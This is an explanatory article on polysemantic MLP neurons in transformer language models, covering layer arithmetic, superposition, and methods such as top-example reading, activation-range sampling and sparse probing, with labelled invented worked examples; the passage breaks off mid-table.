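# Polysemantic MLP neurons in transformer language models

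## What is an MLP neuron, and when is it called polysemantic?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, one of 512 in a very small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a server to fetch a page) and Korean text. The term came from research on vision models, where the classic example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

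Such neurons are a practical problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Someone who sees that the neuron above is active still doesn't know which of four very different kinds of text the model is processing. These neurons are also puzzling, because the way the layer does its arithmetic gives us a reason to expect one meaning per neuron.

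### From a token to a neuron and back

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or, for many characters outside the Latin alphabet, parts of a single character. At each position, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

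The residual stream carries a vector for each token from the model's input to its output. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up. Each layer then reads the current vector through a linear map and adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is just the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

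Transformers usually alternate attention layers, which move information from one position to another, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. MLP layers are also called feed-forward layers. A neuron in an MLP layer can still respond to something that spans many tokens, such as a dialogue, because attention has already brought information about earlier tokens into the vector at the current position.

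The MLP layer computes

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector at one position, $W_{\text{in}}$ has one row of input weights per neuron, $b$ has one bias per neuron, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ has one column of output weights per neuron. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that comes out of $\sigma$, and its value on a given token is its activation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the formula with two further pieces, a normalisation of $x$ before the first map and a second bias after the last one. The example below leaves both out.

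Take a residual stream with only three dimensions, and a neuron with input weights (1.5, 1, −0.5) and bias −0.5. Suppose that a token inside a citation has the vector (2, 0, 1), a token inside an HTTP request (0, 2, 1), and a token of ordinary prose (0, 0, 1). For the citation, the sum that goes into the nonlinearity is

$$1.5\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0 - 0.5\cdot 1 - 0.5 = 2.$$

The same sum is 1 for the HTTP request and −1 for prose. The simplest common nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the three activations are 2, 1 and 0. This neuron is therefore active for two kinds of text, citations and HTTP requests, and inactive for prose.

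Now the output side. Let the neuron's output weights be (1, 0.5, −1). With an activation of 2 it adds (2, 1, −2) to the residual stream. The model's last step, the unembedding, takes the dot product of the stream with one vector per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that vector with the neuron's output weights is the neuron's logit weight for the token. With a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit weight | Effect in a citation (activation 2) | Effect in an HTTP request (activation 1) |
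|---|---|---|---|---|
| "et" | (2, 0, 0.5) | +1.5 | +3 | +1.5 |
| "Host" | (0, 2, 0) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| "the" | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "dinner" | (−0.5, 0, 1) | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

The neuron promotes "et", as in "et al.", and "Host", which begins a line in HTTP requests. It promotes both tokens in both contexts, because a neuron has a single list of logit weights and its activation can only scale that list up or down. Inside the HTTP request, it raises "et" more than "Host". If the model still predicts well in both contexts, other neurons must be correcting for this.

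The logit weights of all neurons form the matrix $W_U W_{\text{out}}$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues note that this linear relation holds for the last MLP layer of any transformer (normalisation aside). In earlier layers it describes only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, because later layers also process the neuron's output. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so Bricken and colleagues shift each list of logit weights to have a median of zero. They also give three reasons why logit weights could overstate a real effect: the weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations, the promoted tokens may already be extremely unlikely wherever the unit is active, and the linear treatment of the final normalisation may be a poor approximation.

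### Why a single neuron might mean something

Interpretability researchers say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates aren't expected to mean anything in particular. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the coordinates would change but the model would behave identically.

The same trick fails inside the MLP layer because the nonlinearity sits between the two matrices. If two neurons have pre-activation values (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotation has changed the function that the layer computes, which distinguishes the original coordinates from the rotated ones.

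*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models* has a formal version of this for GeLU, the nonlinearity in most of the models discussed below.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) contains a theorem about which invertible linear maps one can move from one side of the nonlinearity to the other. For GeLU, only permutations qualify, so one can renumber the neurons but not mix them. ReLU also allows positive rescaling, so doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. An activation of 4 in one ReLU neuron is therefore not necessarily "more" than an activation of 2 in another.

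All this makes the neuron a sensible place to look for meaning, but *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that a coordinate-wise nonlinearity makes alignment between neurons and meaningful properties plausible, not guaranteed. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 found individual neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random linear combinations of neurons. For language models, the 2021 framework paper gives reasons for optimism, including that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. It then reports that neurons were much harder to form hypotheses about than expected, except for a group about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

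### ReLU, GeLU and gated layers

ReLU neurons have a clear off state, exactly zero. GeLU neurons do not. The function is

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, describe the difference as weighting inputs by their magnitude where ReLU gates them by their sign. One can also picture a random gate that lets $z$ through with probability $\Phi(z)$ and otherwise outputs zero; GeLU is the average output of that gate, a reading that *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) sets out. At $z = -1$ the gate opens about 16% of the time, so the average is about −0.16.

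GeLU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged (2 becomes 1.95) and maps strongly negative ones to near zero (−3 becomes −0.004). In between, the curve dips to a minimum of about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$. In the worked example, a GeLU neuron on ordinary prose would have an activation of −0.16 where the ReLU neuron had zero, and would lower the logit of "et" by about 0.24. The effect is small, but it shows that an inactive GeLU neuron can have a nonzero activation. Counting how often a neuron is active therefore requires choosing a threshold, and switching a neuron off by setting it to zero may raise its activation.

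Many newer models, the Llama family among them, use gated layers, which compute two linear maps of $x$ and multiply the results coordinate by coordinate:

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{in}}x\big)$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is often SiLU, $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$, which *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) describes as similar to GeLU. Unlike either function, the product of the gate and the other factor can be strongly negative. If the gate's input is 2 and the other factor is −3, the activation is about 1.76 × (−3) = −5.3. A gated neuron can thus be strongly active in both directions, and each direction promotes the tokens that the other suppresses. Looking only at the texts with the highest activations would miss those where the activation is strongly negative. The coordinates remain special, since multiplication coordinate by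 coordinate also breaks the rotational symmetry.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

To call a neuron's roles "unrelated" one needs some idea of what counts as a single role. The usual word is feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is Korean text". No stricter definition has won general agreement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three:

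- Any function of the input could count as a feature. But then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", and no neuron could ever be polysemantic.
- A feature could be a property that humans understand. This rules out properties that a model has discovered and people have not, such as some unknown chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold.
- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They had this version in mind for their paper, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

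Gurnee and colleagues take the second, practical approach and define a feature as an interpretable property that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. They add that the classification depends largely on what one counts as a single feature. A neuron that activates on Python, C and Java is monosemantic if "programming code" is the feature. If each language is its own feature, the neuron has three roles, but they are closely related. A neuron that activates on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is more clearly polysemantic, because no ordinary description covers those four and excludes the rest of the corpus.

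Even then, the neuron might track some real property that humans have not thought of. *Softmax Linear Units* considers this possibility for the vision neuron that responds to cat heads, cars and paws. The paper does not completely rule out a deep commonality, but finds it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped together several features, each understandable by itself. That seems right as a default, but it rests on simplicity, so a good enough single explanation would override it.

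Polysemanticity is an observed property of a neuron, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* makes the same distinction, and Bricken and colleagues call superposition "one potential cause". Gurnee and colleagues are less careful and define polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition, so their definition assumes the hypothesis.

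A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, even with only two neurons. Suppose that the layer represents feature A by the activations (1, 0.5) and feature B by (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both features, so if A and B are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. But because there are only two features for two neurons, a later layer can recover the strength of each feature exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines a representation as being in superposition if $W^{T}W$ is not invertible, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. In this example $W^{T}W$ is invertible. With a third feature it would not be, because three directions in two dimensions cannot be linearly independent, and some combinations of features would produce the same activations as others. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis and therefore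 no neurons that could be called polysemantic.

So a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove that its layer is in superposition. If the layer is in superposition, a direction across many neurons would be a better unit of analysis than a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues looked for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time.

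### The models

Most of the detailed evidence on polysemantic neurons in language models comes from three groups of models, all with ungated ReLU or GeLU layers.

| Model | MLP layers | Residual stream dimensions | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues | 1 | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
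| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

The one-layer transformer has one attention layer and one MLP layer with ReLU. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and trained a second copy from a different random starting point to check which findings recur. They chose such a small model partly because its MLP layer is also its last layer, which makes each neuron's effect on the logits nearly linear. Their findings may not carry over to deeper models.

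Pythia is a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, also trained on the Pile. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven of them, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which makes it possible to check whether neurons behave differently in larger models. The models use GeLU. Unlike in the standard design, the attention and MLP layers of each block run in parallel, so the MLP neurons do not receive the output of attention in the same block. This matters when tracing effects through the model.

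GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes. The models use GeLU, and each block applies attention before the MLP layer. OpenAI trained them on web pages rather than the Pile, so a difference between a GPT-2 neuron and a Pythia neuron may be due to either the training text or the architecture.

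## How can one tell that a neuron has several unrelated roles?

The oldest method is to run a large corpus through the model, collect the texts on which the neuron takes its highest values (its top activating examples), and read them. Vision researchers were already using this method in 2009. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied it systematically to a language model.

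### Reading the top examples

Geva and colleagues studied a model with 16 layers, 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. They split the training text into sentences and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence, so "I love dogs" yields three values, for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, a graduate student in natural language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, wrote down every pattern that occurred in at least three of them, and marked each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

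The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 on. For example, the top examples for one neuron in the first layer ended in "substitutes", while those for one in the last layer were about TV shows. A further test on 1,600 neurons supported this difference between layers. Deleting the last token of a top example changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

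An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron does not by itself show widespread polysemanticity, because two patterns in one neuron can be closely related. The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5. The student who labelled them found that 21 end in the word "press" and four concern news and the press, with three prefixes in both groups. These two patterns are hardly unrelated roles. Two of the three unlabelled prefixes end in "switched", which could be a real second role, but the student could not record it because a pattern needed three examples. The number of patterns can therefore be higher or lower than the number of unrelated roles. Geva and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons respond to recognisable patterns at all, not how many unrelated ones each neuron has.

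Whether two patterns are unrelated also depends on what counts as a single feature. One can try to write a single description that covers all the patterns, then check whether it predicts which other texts activate the neuron. This is easy for "press", but the check requires looking beyond the top examples.

### Why top examples can mislead

A neuron's top 25 prefixes are a tiny fraction of those it responds to. Geva and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical prefix, so the average neuron must be active on at least a tenth of all prefixes. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, that is about 10 million prefixes, and the top 25 are only two or three in every million of them.

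Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons appear monosemantic in their top examples but respond to a mix of inputs at lower activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) likewise found that lower activations often come from very different inputs, which one can't reliably predict from the high activations, and that the highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. They evaluated their explanations on vision models, so that percentage may differ for language models.

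The choice of corpus also affects how many roles a neuron appears to have. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, reports that units in BERT, a language model that reads the words on both sides of a position, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when they encode something far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to the text that researchers use, since common corpora cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. A unit that responds to several kinds of sentence will look simple if the corpus has only one of them.

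Bolukbasi and colleagues report the same effect for weighted sums of several units' activations. The other cause they name is the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Geometry could matter, for example, if similar sentences have similar vectors. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction would then tend to be near each other, and so have something in common.

The illusion may be weaker or stronger for MLP neurons in other models, because it comes partly from BERT's embedding space. It still counts against judging neurons by their top examples. If weighted sums of units can also seem to have a simple meaning, then a simple-looking set of top examples doesn't show that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern in three of 25 prefixes would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences. That is probably true, but random weighted sums of neurons would be a stricter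 comparison.

Using a larger sample can also change what one finds. Gurnee and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 examples for one neuron in the smallest Pythia model, taken from a 10-billion-token corpus, were the same fragment of a German word, which had not stood out in a smaller sample.

### Sampling the whole activation range

One way to look for additional roles is to read examples from every part of the neuron's activation range. Bricken and colleagues thought that their group's earlier evaluations had relied too heavily on top examples. For a blinded rating of neurons and dictionary features, they divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width and drew examples evenly from them. The annotator scored each interval separately against one overall hypothesis. If a neuron's upper intervals fit the hypothesis but its lower ones don't, the neuron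 may have a second role.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report that a unit's roles occupy roughly separate intervals of activation in GPT-2, two BERT models and Llama-3.2-3B. They took texts with known labels, such as news articles about sport, business, technology or world affairs, and plotted a unit's activations separately for each label. For the units most responsive to a label, the curves were bell-shaped, with different centres and limited overlap. The curves overlapped more in less responsive units and in the early layers of GPT-2, where separate curves emerged only around layers 5 and 6. In one Llama unit, typical activations came from articles about computer chips, and the highest ones came from articles that mixed technology with business, such as one on subscription plans for Wi-Fi.

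This evidence has two limits. The units are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons. Technology news and business news about technology companies are also related topics, so this Llama unit could be responding to one property that varies in strength. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's categories overlap across activation ranges and that the ranges become more uniform as activation rises. A range may therefore not correspond to a single role, so it is also necessary to count what each range contains.

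Counting requires an automatic test for each suspected context. Bricken and colleagues scored each string by how much more likely it was in the context than in the whole corpus. For Arabic script they used the relevant blocks of Unicode characters, and for DNA they modelled random strings of the letters A, C, G and T. They then tested a dictionary feature for Arabic script across its range of activations. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5.

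Such tests misclassify some text. The DNA test missed sequences containing spaces, and the base64 test also accepted hexadecimal strings, which a different dictionary feature responds to. Someone has to read the cases where the test and the activation disagree before calling them a second role. For many contexts, like text about fantasy games, no simple test exists. Gurnee and colleagues also use a method that takes less work and doesn't require guessing the contexts. They compute the neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary.

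The counts should be raw counts from ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles. These barely affected the score because the comparison set consisted of random tokens that weren't paper titles, and section titles are rare among such tokens.

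Counting every active token equally gives too much weight to very weak activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore also weight each token by its activation, so that each context is measured by its share of the neuron's total output. This weighting is easiest to justify in their one-layer model, where a unit's effect on the logits is nearly linear.

The last check is whether the tokens that the neuron promotes make sense for each suspected role. This works best near the end of a model. One neuron in layer 15 promoted the token "part" most strongly, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the neuron's top 50 examples, such as a sentence that breaks off at "in large". Such cases are rare. Geva and colleagues compared each neuron's most promoted token with the word that followed its top example, and found almost no agreement in layers 1 to 10. Agreement reached about 3.5% in the upper layers,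 far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. So if the tokens that an early-layer neuron promotes don't make sense for a suspected role, that is very weak evidence against the role.

### An invented example

Suppose that a neuron is active on 62,000 tokens of a corpus and has a maximum activation of 10. It responds strongly to chess notation and more weakly to recipes, and it's barely active on 20,000 assorted other tokens. The numbers are made up:

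| Activation range | Chess tokens | Recipe tokens | Other tokens | Summed activation, chess | Summed activation, recipes | Summed activation, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 36,000 | 0 |
| 0–2 | 0 | 24,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 |

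Recipes account for 80% of this neuron's total activation and chess for 16%, but the 2,000 examples that activate it most strongly are all about chess. Anyone who reads only the top examples, whether 20 or 2,000, will call it a chess neuron.

Reading 20 random active tokens instead would reveal the recipes but might miss the chess. Only 3.2% of the active tokens are chess, so the sample has about a 52% chance of containing none. Four examples from each of the five ranges would give eight from chess, at least eight from recipes, and four from the lowest range, where both recipes and other text occur. Weighting by activation also reduces the share of the assorted text, which makes up 32% of the active tokens but 4% of the total activation.

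Which role is more important depends on whether one measures total output or activation per token. Recipes account for most of the neuron's output over the corpus, but its average activation on chess tokens is 8, four times that on recipe tokens. If the tokens promoted by the neuron's logit weights include both chess moves and words like "tablespoon", the neuron probably helps with both kinds of text. If they include only chess moves, the activation on recipes may be a side effect that other neurons have to cancel.

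Even this procedure can miss a role that is rare in the corpus. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about neurons that seem to respond only to French. A sufficiently rare second role won't show up in random samples or averages, so one would have to search for the top activating examples in collections with little French. The researchers consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Finding a second role is easier, provided that it is really distinct from the first.

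### Broad categories, unions and compositions

A neuron can look mixed without having unrelated roles, often because its category is broader than expected. While looking for neurons that respond to athletes, Gurnee and colleagues found some that seemed specific to the athletes of one sport. Their average activations per token showed that they respond to the sport in general, including athletes' names. The hockey neuron was an exception and seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Someone who found hockey players and other Canadian subjects among its examples might call it polysemantic, although they are all related to Canada.

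A neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues is harder to classify. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and many of the tokens it promotes are Russian or Korean. The neuron could have one broad role, detecting non-English text, but Bricken and colleagues think that several languages share it, which does the model little harm because a text is rarely in two languages at once. One could test this by measuring the fraction of each language's tokens that activate the neuron, since raw counts mostly reflect how common each language is in the corpus. Similar fractions for all languages would favour the single broad role, while activity on an arbitrary selection of languages would favour sharing.

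A neuron can also respond to several related things that no everyday word covers. One neuron in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied activates on passive verbs, on prepositions next to them, and on past participles in phrases that modify a noun. In "the letter written by her", it might activate on both "written" and "by". Three patterns in a list of examples would therefore make up one fairly coherent grammatical role.

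Unions cause a different confusion when one counts the neurons needed to detect a feature. If no single neuron predicts "athlete" well but several together do, the feature could be in superposition, or the model could have one neuron per sport. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking which neurons are active together. With one neuron per sport, only one of them activates for a given athlete.

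That check fails for compositions, where several properties hold at once. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent a living female soccer player by activating these two neurons and a soccer neuron together, with each neuron having only one role. But if one sorted the gender neuron's examples by occupation, the neuron would seem to have separate roles for soccer players, actresses and politicians. Comparing men and women within each occupation would remove that impression.

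### One word with two meanings

A neuron that is active on "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers may have two unrelated roles, or it may just respond to the word. The neuron with the "press" pattern is ambiguous in the same way, since its examples include both pressing a button and a press conference. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate overlap due to word form from overlap due to meaning.

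They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses from SemCor, a corpus in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They then paired sentences in four ways and measured the cosine similarity of the MLP activations at the last token of the word in question. The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
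| Same word | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Different words | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The important comparison is between the 0.5 and the 0.3. The first is the similarity of sentences that share a word but not its meaning, and the second that of sentences with synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between these two values by the difference between the largest and the smallest value:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{0.6 - 0.2} = 0.5$$

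If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $m$, this ratio equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$. In the example, $w$ is 0.3 and $m$ is 0.1, so a ratio of 0.5 means word form contributes three times as much as meaning. The formula holds if the two contributions simply add, and Ait Hou and Hwa found that they nearly do.

The comparison covered nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters: BERT, the related model ELECTRA, two sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of Llama 2. In all of them, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2 small, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form contributed about 6.5 times as much as meaning in the first layer and about 1.8 times as much in the last. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity over all layers was 0.117 for the same word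 with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

The direction of this result seems solid, and it held for Wikipedia sentences in the three models that Ait Hou and Hwa retested. Its size is harder to interpret, because two occurrences of "bank" have exactly the same form while synonyms seldom have exactly the same meaning, which biases the comparison towards word form. Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the effect isn't simply inherited from the token embeddings, because the ratio is higher in the first layer of GPT-2 small (0.735) than in the embeddings alone (0.713). But the difference is small, and from the second layer on the ratio is below the embedding value. One could equally describe this as the identity of the input word gradually fading.

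They also picked out the individual GPT-2 neurons that responded to each word most consistently and specifically, without using the sense labels. Of these, 67.3% barely distinguished the two senses and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. The selection method partly explains this, because a neuron that responds steadily to every sentence containing "bank" can't respond very differently to lenders and rivers. In a more informative test, classifiers that used neurons with strong sense differences identified the right sense 91% of the time. Classifiers that used neurons without them did so 42% of the time, which is close to chance. Both kinds of classifier identified the word itself about 85% of the time.

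Some neurons appear polysemantic because they respond to a single word form that has several meanings. For neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form, though this figure applies only to a test set of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word form, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 lost the label, compared with an average of 10.4% across all layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected only the 50 neurons most tied to each word. Still, most flagged neurons kept the label, and a shared word can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

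## Which Pythia neurons fire on unrelated phrases and grammatical contexts?

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that pick out a short phrase such as "prime factors" almost perfectly in a controlled test, but also activate on many unrelated phrases in ordinary text. They found these neurons by sparse probing, which searches a layer for the few neurons that best predict a chosen property of the text.

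### How sparse probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as whether the current token is a passive verb, from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe can give a weight to every neuron in a layer, while a k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. When k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to a single neuron's activation.

Choosing the neurons is hard because even a layer of the smallest Pythia, with its 2,048 neurons, has about 1.4 billion different sets of three. The simplest method is to compute each neuron's average activation on tokens with the property and on tokens without it, then keep the k neurons with the largest differences. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with more elaborate methods, one of which can in principle prove that it has found the best set when k is small. Averaged over all models and properties, the single neurons these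 methods chose had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.76 for random ones. So the choice among these methods matters little, and even random neurons carry a fair amount of information about most properties.

The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision is the fraction of flagged tokens that really have the property, and recall is the fraction of tokens with the property that the probe flags:

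$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test set has 200 passive verbs and 800 other tokens, and a neuron is above its cut-off on 190 of the passive verbs and 60 of the other tokens. Its precision is 190/250 = 0.76, its recall is 190/200 = 0.95, and its F1 score is 0.84.

Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for over 100 properties on seven Pythia models and scored them on held-out examples. The properties included the programming language of a source file, the grammatical role of a word and the occupation of a named person. For some properties, no small set of neurons was enough. Probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspect that these probes detected something like the model's response to an unexpected word rather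 than falsehood itself.

### High recall with low precision

The neuron in the example above fires on most passive verbs, but it also fires on many words that aren't passive verbs. It could be polysemantic, or it could respond to a single property that is broader than "passive verb". For example, a probe for politicians' names might select a neuron that responds to all political content.

Precision also depends on the mix of examples in the test set. If the same neuron were tested on 8,000 other tokens instead of 800 and still activated on 7.5% of them, it would produce 600 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 0.76 to 0.24. Moving the cut-off or giving one class more weight during training also trades precision against recall. Low precision is therefore a reason to read the false alarms and determine whether they are related to the property.

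High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is "French text".

### Neurons for two-word phrases

A language model's tokens are often the wrong units for understanding text. "Social security" is two tokens, but its meaning isn't the sum of its parts. "Harvard" is one token after a space and two tokens ("Har" and "vard") otherwise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in *Softmax Linear Units* that early layers "de-tokenize" the input, combining tokens into more meaningful units. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that a model would need far more of these units than it has neurons, so phrases would be a good place to look for neurons with several roles.

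The researchers started from the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test portion of the Pile. They dropped those in which one word made the other too easy to predict, then chose by hand the ones whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The 21 remaining phrases included "prime factors", "side effects", "living room" and "blood pressure". For each phrase, they collected 24-token snippets: up to 2,000 ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word after a different word. For "social security", the negative examples would include snippets ending in "social media" and "national security". The probe used only the activations at the last token.

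This design rules out the confound that Ait Hou and Hwa studied, because a neuron that merely responds to the word "security" would wrongly fire on "national security". Flagging every snippet would give an F1 score of 0.33, but many individual neurons separated the phrase from its parts almost perfectly.

A single neuron can detect a two-word phrase with simple arithmetic, once an attention layer has copied information about the previous token to the current position. For example, a ReLU neuron could have a bias of −1 and input weights that add 1 if the previous token is "social" and 1 if the current token is "security". Its activation would be 1 on "social security" and 0 if only one of the words is present. In Pythia, layer 1 is the earliest layer that can do this (numbering starts at 0), because the MLP neurons in layer 0 depend only on the current token.

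When Gurnee and colleagues measured the same neurons on a much larger and more varied corpus, they found them active on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams (sequences of n tokens). The probe could not have revealed this because its negative examples for "prime factors" all contained "prime" or "factors", so they hardly tested the neuron's response to other text. A neuron could get a perfect score even if most of its activity occurred on other phrases.

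Their most detailed example is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. In a sample of 300 million tokens, it responded to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant". Its top examples in 10 billion tokens were mostly the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty), and didn't show either of the other responses.

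It is hard to think of a plausible property that "prime factors", "International Coven" and *Schönheit* share. They have no word in common and come from different kinds of text, so this neuron is a stronger case than one that responds to both hockey players and Canada. It may be an extreme example, but the researchers also print unrelated n-grams for neuron 0 in layer 1 of all seven models. A neuron's number is unrelated to what it does, so these seven neurons are close to a random sample, though one too small to estimate what fraction of early neurons behave this way.

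Gurnee and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed to predict compound words stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. They suggest that common phrases are useful enough for even small models to learn, while only larger models have dedicated neurons for facts about people.

### Three mixed neurons and "social security"

When a neuron is active for several phrases, its activation alone isn't enough to tell which phrase is present, but the activations of several neurons together can be. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all activate on "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each neuron also responds to other inputs, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does. Yet the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations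 they observed.

The following numbers are invented to show how this can work:

| Text ends in | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "national security" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "social media" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "credit card" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "blood pressure" | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| "gene expression" | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |

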